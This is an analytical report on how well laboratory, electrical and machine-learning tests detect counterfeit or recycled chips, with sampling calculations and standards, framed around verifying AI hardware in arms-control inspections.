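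In *On The Limits of Test in Assuring the Integrity of Products*, Cohen and Lee (2014) discuss a trial in which 11 laboratories each received one counterfeit and one authentic part. One laboratory passed the counterfeit, two rejected the authentic part, and another could not reach a conclusion. From these results, Cohen and Lee calculate an 18% rate of missed counterfeits and a 28% rate of false alarms. Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre serving the Pentagon.

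Those percentages seem to include the undecided laboratory as wrong on both parts. Without it, the rates are 10% and 20%. The trial was also very small, so two false alarms from ten laboratories are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

When counterfeits are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate means that most of the lots a test flags are genuine. Cohen and Lee's lowest estimate is that 1.3% of the Defense Logistics Agency's purchases, which are mostly obsolete parts, are counterfeit. If laboratories tested 1,000 such lots with the published error rates, they would catch about 11 of the 13 counterfeit lots and wrongly flag about 276 genuine ones. Only one in 27 flagged lots would be counterfeit. An inspector checking a government's AI chips could hardly accuse it of cheating on that evidence, and would need to run a better test first.

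Later trials have not settled the error rate. Foster (2022), who managed the agency's work on obsolete parts, reported that several comparisons had found error rates typically above 10% and as high as 64%. These figures include both missed counterfeits and false alarms. Laboratories with higher staff turnover were less accurate, which suggests that much of the skill depends on individual staff. The organisers gave each laboratory feedback, and results improved from year to year.

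Both kinds of error matter in practice to Foster's agency. A missed counterfeit removes the protection the test was supposed to give, and a false alarm can delay the replacement of an obsolete part by months or years.

A larger blind study ended in December 2020. *Machine Vision Pilot (MVP) and Microelectronic Authenticity and Security, Evaluation and Research* (Azarian, Das and Campbell) describes how Congress ordered a pilot programme to test machine vision for authenticating chips, and how the researchers included conventional laboratory tests. Richman (2022) reports that the conventional tests covered five part numbers, including recycled, re-marked and cloned chips. The laboratories reported substantially different defects, but visual inspection was particularly effective for all five part numbers. This supports the GAO result, with the advantage that the laboratories also had authentic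 parts to examine.

The two studies are not fully independent, because SMT was also a partner in the blind study and its list of contributors includes Sharpe. That probably reflects how few specialists there are, but a check by an outside group would still be useful.

*Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods* (Richman, Azarian and colleagues, 2025) presents what it calls the first collection of quantitative data on counterfeit testing, including how individual methods performed. It concludes that standard methods effectively detect re-marked and cloned parts. But two of the cloned part numbers had few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could have corrected.

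### What the test standards require

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the main American standards for these tests. The standards matter partly because of defence contracts. Circuits Assembly's *JEDEC's New JESD243* explains that a 2016 rule sorted defence suppliers into three categories and introduced risk-based methods for inspecting, testing and authenticating parts.

AS5553 is for companies that buy chips and build them into equipment. SAE International published Revision E, *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts; Avoidance, Detection, Mitigation, and Disposition*, in November 2025. According to ERAI, the precautions vary with how critical the application is and how reliable the equipment has to be. Companies are meant to pass the requirements down to their suppliers.

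Independent distributors have their own standard, SAE International's AS6081. Revision A, *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023), covers how to choose reliable sources, assess the risk of counterfeits, and control and report suspect parts.

AS6171 tells laboratories how to test. Revision A, SAE International's *Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2018), appears to be the current version of the main document. It applies once someone has decided to use parts they cannot trace to the manufacturer, or has another reason for suspicion. According to ERAI (2017), the version of AS6081 then in force required only light swipes with acetone, while AS6171 also required a more aggressive version of the test.

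*SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022) describes how the standard sets the amount of testing according to five risk tiers, from very low to critical. The tier depends on the supplier, the chip's role in the product and the worst effect of the product's failure, with adjustments for the chip's availability and any earlier problem reports. A laboratory that receives no risk assessment must use at least the moderate tier.

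At that tier, the example for a complex chip begins with a visual inspection of the whole lot. The laboratory then takes a sample, inspects it visually in more detail, checks it for re-marking and resurfacing, measures it, and performs X-ray fluorescence, X-ray imaging, decapsulation and a simple electrical test. The example does not include electron microscopy, which ten of GAO's 12 purchases failed.

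The standard lists 69 defects that may indicate a counterfeit. At the moderate tier, the target confidence for detecting a defect is 65%, so the chance of catching a counterfeit also depends on how many defects it has. If each defect independently has a 65% chance of detection, a chip with three relevant defects would fail at least one check about 96% of the time, while a careful clone with only one would fail 65% of the time. These percentages are only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, listed unbiased data on the tests' effectiveness among the field's needs.

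A companion document, SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), lets a laboratory choose the tests that cover the most defects within a given budget and time. This optimisation does not apply to the critical tier.

PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit laboratories, summarises the rules for reaching a verdict. One conclusive indicator, such as a completely different die or an empty package, can be enough, but several weak ones may not be. The laboratory has to state whether it compared the part with an authentic sample, the limits in a data sheet, or only other chips in the lot. If it finds nothing, it reports that the parts passed the required tests and showed no evidence of counterfeiting, which is a weaker claim than calling them authentic.

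The same rules address the trick Vasquez used to hide failed tests. A laboratory must do a visual inspection, even if the customer didn't order one, and must report every test it performs. A buyer who knows the standard should therefore be suspicious of a report without a visual inspection.

The standard is better suited to chips than to finished cards or servers. In 2022 Azarian listed a separate method for circuit assemblies as still under development. The release then in force also did not cover tampered parts, though the committee was working on methods for them.

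### The cost of being sure

The test laboratory NTS, in *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, quotes $800–2,000 to screen a typical lot of fewer than 200 parts. The price depends on whether a visual inspection exposes the problem or the laboratory has to open chips. The quote comes from an advertisement, so a difficult part may cost more. Cohen and Lee estimate roughly $2,000 for a simple incoming test under AS5553 and $7,500 for outside testing under AS6081.

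They use the lower figure to calculate when testing is worthwhile. In their example, an undetected counterfeit lot costs $2.7 million, based on a case in the Senate committee's report, and dealing with each suspect lot costs $1,000. If 1.3% of lots are counterfeit, the expected loss without testing is $35,100 per lot. Testing with the error rates from the 11-laboratory trial reduces the total to $8,605, including the cost of the test. If only 0.01% are counterfeit, the expected loss is $270 without testing and $2,328 with it.

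On the same assumptions, testing starts to pay when about one lot in 1,000 is counterfeit. With the $7,500 test, the threshold rises to about one in 285. Cohen and Lee conclude that buying from a trustworthy supplier is usually better than testing parts from a doubtful one. An arms-control inspector doesn't have that choice, and has to check whatever hardware the other side owns.

*Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), a slide presentation, says the standard test methods take several hours per part. At three hours each, one person would need more than four working weeks to test 59 chips. The presentation also says the methods detect only physical defects and deal only with recycled and re-marked parts. Azarian describes a broader scope for AS6171 that includes cloned and overproduced chips.

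Opening an AI processor destroys it, so the cost includes the chip as well as the laboratory's fee. Epoch AI's estimate of the purchases in the Supermicro case implies a price of about $31,000 per chip, so opening 59 would destroy about $1.8 million worth of hardware. An inspector would therefore want to use non-destructive tests first and open only the chips that gave a specific reason for suspicion, though this approach might miss a well-made substitute.

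### How many chips to examine

Under AS6171, laboratories examine every chip for obvious visual defects but use samples for the other tests. The sampling plan allows no failures, according to PJLA. If one part is suspect, testing of the lot stops. The customer then decides whether to continue, perhaps with a larger sample or the whole lot.

The formula for inspecting a data centre also applies to a large lot of chips. If the test always recognises a fake, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of fakes and n is the number of chips picked at random.

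| Share of fakes in the lot | Chance of finding one with 2 chips | Chance with 10 chips | Chips needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 9.75% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 299 |

SMT usually examined two chips per purchase with electron microscopy, and ten of the 12 purchases failed. If only 5% of the chips had been fakes, examining two per purchase would have exposed about one purchase in ten, so most of the chips in those purchases must have been re-marked.

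A more careful seller can mix a few fakes into a genuine lot. Cohen and Lee call this "salting" and say it has already happened. Salting breaks the assumption in traditional quality control that chips with the same date and lot code come from the same production, and that a few can therefore represent the rest.

Small lots need slightly smaller samples, because each genuine chip the laboratory sets aside raises the chance that the next one is fake. Cohen and Lee say the Defense Logistics Agency typically buys lots of 168 chips. If eight of those were fake, or just under 5%, the laboratory would need to sample 52 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one fake. Decapsulating that sample would still destroy almost a third of the lot.

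A test that misses some fakes requires a larger sample. If it missed 18% of them, as in the 11-laboratory trial, a large lot with 5% fakes would need a sample of 72 chips instead of 59. But a larger sample also makes false alarms more likely, especially when a single failure can reject the lot. If the test wrongly failed 1% of genuine chips, independently of one another, a sample of 59 would raise a false alarm in about 45% of entirely genuine lots.

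Even testing every item won't expose a fake if the test checks only a label that someone has moved to it from a genuine item. The inspector must also be able to choose any item in the lot. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 AI processors, 50 of them fake, and the operator picks the 59 that an inspector may test. If the operator picks only genuine ones, the inspector has no chance of finding a fake, even though 5% of the lot is fake. In the Supermicro case, the auditor who allegedly relied on a broker's photographs had even less choice.

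Picking processors at random doesn't help if the inspector accepts a replacement whenever the operator says one is broken. With 50 fakes among 1,000 processors, the operator would need that excuse for an average of only about three of the 59 picks. To keep the sample random, the inspector has to examine the unavailable processors too, or count each one as a failure until the operator produces it.

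Commercial testing has a similar weakness. Under the procedure Azarian describes, the customer sends the parts to the laboratory. If the customer is the seller, the laboratory may test genuine chips while the buyer receives others with the same lot code. A buyer can avoid this by choosing the sample from the delivered goods and sending it directly to the laboratory.

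## Electrical measurements and image recognition as tests for counterfeits

Opening a used chip from the original manufacturer reveals little, because the die is genuine and only its claimed history is false. A seller who cleaned the chip carefully and kept its original marking would leave much less of the external evidence that exposed the parts GAO bought. Electrical tests can look for signs of use, because transistors slow slightly as they wear. The tests leave the chip intact, so a buyer could test every chip in a delivery.

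### What ordinary electrical tests catch

A functional test checks whether a chip does its job. For a memory chip, this means storing data and reading it back at different speeds, voltages and temperatures. A parametric test measures electrical properties, such as the current a chip draws, and compares them with the data sheet or a genuine part.

According to Guin and colleagues, functional tests can expose a wrong die or an empty package. These tests can also expose a chip re-marked as a higher grade if the laboratory tests it at that grade's limits. Guin and colleagues give the example of a chip that failed at −35°C although it was rated for colder conditions.

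A very simple parametric test distinguished counterfeit chips from genuine ones at Oklahoma State University. *WIP* (Mehraban, Azmeen-ur-Rahman and Hu, 2025) describes how nearly every student in an electronics course there received a fake TL074 amplifier in autumn 2024. The fakes were hard to tell from genuine parts by eye and amplified low-frequency signals correctly, but in the students' circuit their useful range ended at about 22 kHz, compared with 197 kHz for a genuine part.

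The team measured 13 genuine chips and eight fakes. With no input signal, the genuine chips drew an average of 1.89 milliamps per amplifier and the fakes 0.42. The values within each group varied so little that the team calculated an error rate of less than about five in a million for a threshold of 0.63 milliamps. But after the spring 2025 course, teaching assistants reported fakes that had passed this test and then failed in the circuit, probably because they came from other batches. The calculated error rate applied only to counterfeits like the eight the team measured.

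A used chip that still works is harder to catch. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) say in *Silicon Dating* that recycled chips typically pass both functional and parametric tests, then fail early from wear. This is consistent with ERAI's figures for 2025, in which twice as many suspect counterfeits had passed an electrical test as had failed one.

More thorough testing is expensive. Guin and colleagues say that functional tests are perhaps one of the most expensive methods for complex chips, and that checking all of the manufacturer's requirements may be impractical. Buyers also lack the manufacturer's equipment and test programs.

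### How use slows a chip

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate, the terminal that controls it, passes a threshold. Keeping a transistor on gradually raises this threshold, an effect called bias temperature instability. Switching also wears the transistor, because some of the moving charges, called hot carriers, gain enough energy to damage it. A transistor with a higher threshold switches more slowly and leaks less current when off.

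Koushanfar, Fazzari and colleagues (2012), in *Can EDA Combat the Rise of Electronic Counterfeiting?*, give a formula for bias temperature instability:

ΔV = A · exp(βG) · exp(−E/kT) · t^0.25

Here ΔV is the rise in the threshold, G is the gate voltage, T is the temperature and t is the time under stress. A, β and E are constants for the transistor, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If voltage and temperature stay the same, only the last term changes. A chip used for four years has run 16 times as long as one used for three months, but its threshold has risen only twice as much, because 16^0.25 is 2. Even a few months of use can therefore leave a trace, but a chip's exact age is hard to work out from it.

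Differences between new chips can hide the slowing caused by wear. In a simulation described by Guin and colleagues, a signal path became about 10% slower after one year and 17% slower after four. Suppose a test circuit runs at 100 MHz in an average new chip and at 90 to 110 MHz in others. After a year, the average chip would run at about 91 MHz, still within the normal range for new chips. One that started at 108 MHz would run at about 98 MHz and look like an ordinary new chip. The buyer needs to know the chip's original speed or find something else to compare it with.

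Even a new chip may have some wear if the manufacturer put it through a burn-in before sale.

### Finding something to compare

One way to detect a recycled chip without a genuine one for reference is to compare different parts of the same chip. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) proposes raising the clock speed to measure how long signals take along different paths. Some paths age more than others, so the difference in delay between the most and least affected paths can reveal earlier use. The method needs delays calculated from the chip's design, which an ordinary buyer is unlikely to have.

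Another way to measure speed is with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1. It switches more slowly as its transistors age. A designer can build two of them into a chip as an age sensor, one that ages as the chip runs and one kept as a reference. The difference in their speeds shows roughly how long the chip has been used. In another design, a counter records the time in use and stores it in write-once memory.

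Williams and colleagues cite accuracy above 99% for ring-oscillator sensors after a month of moderate use. But in 2020 they knew of no systems that included ageing sensors, and nobody can add one to a chip that has already been made.

Most processors contain static memory (SRAM), which can serve as an age sensor even though it wasn't designed as one. Each memory cell has two halves that push it toward opposite values when the power comes on, and tiny manufacturing differences determine whether it starts as a 0 or a 1. Storing the same value for a long time wears one half more than the other and makes the cell more likely to start with the opposite of the stored value.

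Programs tend to store more zeros than ones. In the five test programs that Williams and colleagues ran, a bit was a 1 on average only 22.7% of the time, so a used chip's memory should power up with more ones than a new chip's. The two halves of a cell are so close together that manufacturing differences across the whole chip affect both and largely cancel out.

### Experiments on artificially aged chips

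Researchers have tried several of these methods on real chips. Guin and colleagues describe a test based on ordinary factory measurements of a processor. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017), Gao, Ma and colleagues used the start-up patterns of memory, as Williams and colleagues did later. In *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022), Isaka, Shintani and colleagues worked with FPGAs. Users can configure the circuits of these chips, so the researchers could add ring oscillators after purchase.

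| Experiment | Chips | Ageing | Reference needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guin and colleagues | 313 processors | Factory burn-in | New chips of the same model | 100% sorted correctly |
| Gao and colleagues | Three microcontroller boards | 18–108 hours at 80°C | A record of the same chip when new | Both error rates about 0.1% or lower, calculated |
| Williams and colleagues | 18 new microcontrollers, five aged with test programs | 156 hours at 80°C and raised voltage | Statistics from new chips of the same model | 84.1% accuracy, or 92.0% if the program is known, on simulated chips |
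| Isaka and colleagues | 35 FPGAs, nine of them aged | 1–6 hours of stress at 135°C | None | Aged chips detected, except after very short ageing |

The processor experiment had by far the most chips. A program learned the characteristics of new processors from 49 measurements of each chip in half the sample, then detected the wear from burn-in without error. Guin and colleagues still called for more research into whether such methods could identify used parts sold as new. Williams and colleagues cite a later study in which the best non-destructive parametric method correctly classified only 19.2% of recycled microcontrollers.

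When Gao and colleagues read a new chip's memory twice, about 6% of the bits differed. After they aged the chip in an oven for 48 hours, the difference from the original reading was only about one percentage point higher. To get a clearer signal, the team selected bits that also changed when the chip was hot. Of 974 such bits, about 90 would differ from the original record in a new chip and about 154 in an aged one. A threshold of 120 differing bits separates the two with a calculated error rate of about one in 1,000 in each direction.

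Those error rates assume that each bit changes independently and that other chips behave like the three the team tested. Gao and colleagues did not count errors across thousands of chips. They equate the 48 hours in the oven with 22 days of normal use, but their published formula and constants give only about three days. If three days is right, the method is more sensitive than they say, but the discrepancy shows how uncertain the conversion from oven hours to real use is.

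Williams and colleagues used a higher voltage as well as heat, and calculated that 156 hours matched about five years of use. They then simulated 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips from their measurements. Accuracy was 72.9% after the equivalent of 4.6 months and 84.1% after five years. The five-year figure fell to 68.4% when they repeated the calculation with a set of new chips that varied about twice as much, and rose to 97.3% with an unusually uniform set. The same amount of wear is therefore easier to detect when the factory makes chips more consistently.

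Accuracy was only 64–70% on chips that had stored text, which contains a more even mix of zeros and ones. Leaving the aged chips switched off for six weeks let the transistors partly recover and reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

A counterfeiter could also reverse the wear by storing the opposite values under heat and raised voltage. Williams and colleagues estimate that this would take seven days for a chip with five years of use, or 2.8 years if the chip regulates its own voltage. A week of work makes little sense for a cheap microcontroller, but it might for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

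Isaka and colleagues needed no reference because they compared neighbouring areas of the same FPGA, which should run at similar speeds when new. They bought the chips from different distributors at different times, so the test included variation between production lots. During ageing, the working circuit occupied one corner, so that area wore more than its surroundings. A chip that had worn evenly would presumably be harder to recognise as used.

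All four experiments tested chips aged in a laboratory or factory, not parts recovered from discarded equipment. A real recycled chip may have switched on and off for years under varying loads, then been heated for removal from its board, washed in a river and stored for months. Some of that damage could make the chip easier to detect, but time without power could make it harder. The published error rates may therefore not apply to chips from a Shantou workshop.

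### Machine learning on photographs and power traces

The 2014 processor experiment already used machine learning. Later work has tried to automate visual inspection, which had the best results in GAO's investigation. *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoDetect, a 2024 system that learned from microscope images of genuine chips, reached 83% accuracy.

Their own system lets companies train a shared model without showing each other their photographs, and it tries to exclude participants who submit doctored images to corrupt the model. In the main test, it identified all five dishonest participants among the 50, and the final model sorted 94.17% of the test images correctly. The model caught about 95% of the counterfeits, but the published results imply that it also flagged roughly 6% of the genuine chips.

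However, Lodge and colleagues used no real counterfeits. They started with 6,387 photographs of chips and used software to add scratches, smudges, fading and other signs of tampering to 3,000 of them. They did this before dividing the images into training and test sets, so both sets contained the same kinds of alteration. They report no test on an unfamiliar counterfeiter's work or on part types left out of training. The images were 64 by 64 pixels, far too coarse to show the fine sanding marks that an electron microscope reveals.

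A power trace is a recording of how a chip's power consumption changes as it runs a program. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a model on 1,600 traces from a microcontroller running normal software. They then recorded another 2,000 traces from the same microcontroller running altered software. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of normal traces, the model detected 93.2% of the traces from the altered software.

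The paper describes this as catching 93.2% of tampered devices, but all the traces came from one microcontroller in one session. The result therefore provides no evidence about variation between chips, which is the main difficulty in detecting used ones. Detecting altered software is also a different problem from detecting a counterfeit chip. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on one type of chip will not work on another, and may need retraining even after a software update.

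The model's performance also depended on the alteration. It detected almost every trace with an added delay, but only 52.6% of those in which the software changed a single bit of the output, and none of those with a hidden command that did not run during the test. Thummala and colleagues describe the last result as chance-level but report a score of 0 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0 would mean the model rated every trace with the hidden command as more normal than every normal trace. The score may be a mistake. Alternatively, something else may have changed between the recordings, which would also cast doubt on the better results.

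Electromagnetic emissions contain similar information, and a probe can pick them up without touching the chip. Thummala and colleagues preferred power measurements because electromagnetic readings depend on the probe's position and on noise in the room. Mehraban and colleagues write that most advanced detection methods, including those based on emissions, recognise only the chips they were trained on. Neither of the 2026 studies used X-ray images. Thummala and colleagues would X-ray only the few devices that a quicker test had flagged.

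### Use outside research, and on AI chips

Functional tests and basic electrical measurements are routine. Thummala and colleagues say that most organisations rely on functional checks when they accept parts, and the AS6171 example for a complex chip includes a simple electrical test. In 2012, Koushanfar and colleagues reproduced a laboratory's five-level menu of counterfeit tests, which included electrical testing but no measurement of age. In the same paper, the Navy's laboratory listed better detection of ageing among the main challenges. The ageing tests and the two 2026 machine-learning systems still appear to be research methods.

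None of the experiments above used a GPU or an AI accelerator. The nearest work on GPUs concerns their identity rather than their age. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen, 2015) describes reading start-up patterns from the memory of an NVIDIA GTX 295, an old gaming card. These patterns differ from chip to chip, so they can serve as a fingerprint. The researchers could not find a usable fingerprint on a newer GPU or on the AMD processor they studied in most detail.

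The difficulty is reading the memory's start-up values before anything overwrites them. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) notes that these values are not accessible while a chip is running. An inspector would therefore have to restart the processor and read its memory immediately, which the manufacturer's design may prevent. If this were possible, a fingerprint recorded at the factory could show whether the chip in a rack was the registered one, which is more useful for a registry than knowing the chip's age.

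The other methods would also need the manufacturer's help. An outsider can put a ring oscillator on an FPGA but not on a finished GPU, and measuring path delays requires control of the clock and knowledge of the design. But many AI processors run at full load for years, so they may show more wear than the average recycled chip. Koushanfar and colleagues also point out that proving heavy use of any one part of a chip proves that the chip is used, and a large processor has many parts to test. However, a working substitute of the same model and a similar age would pass even a perfect test of wear.
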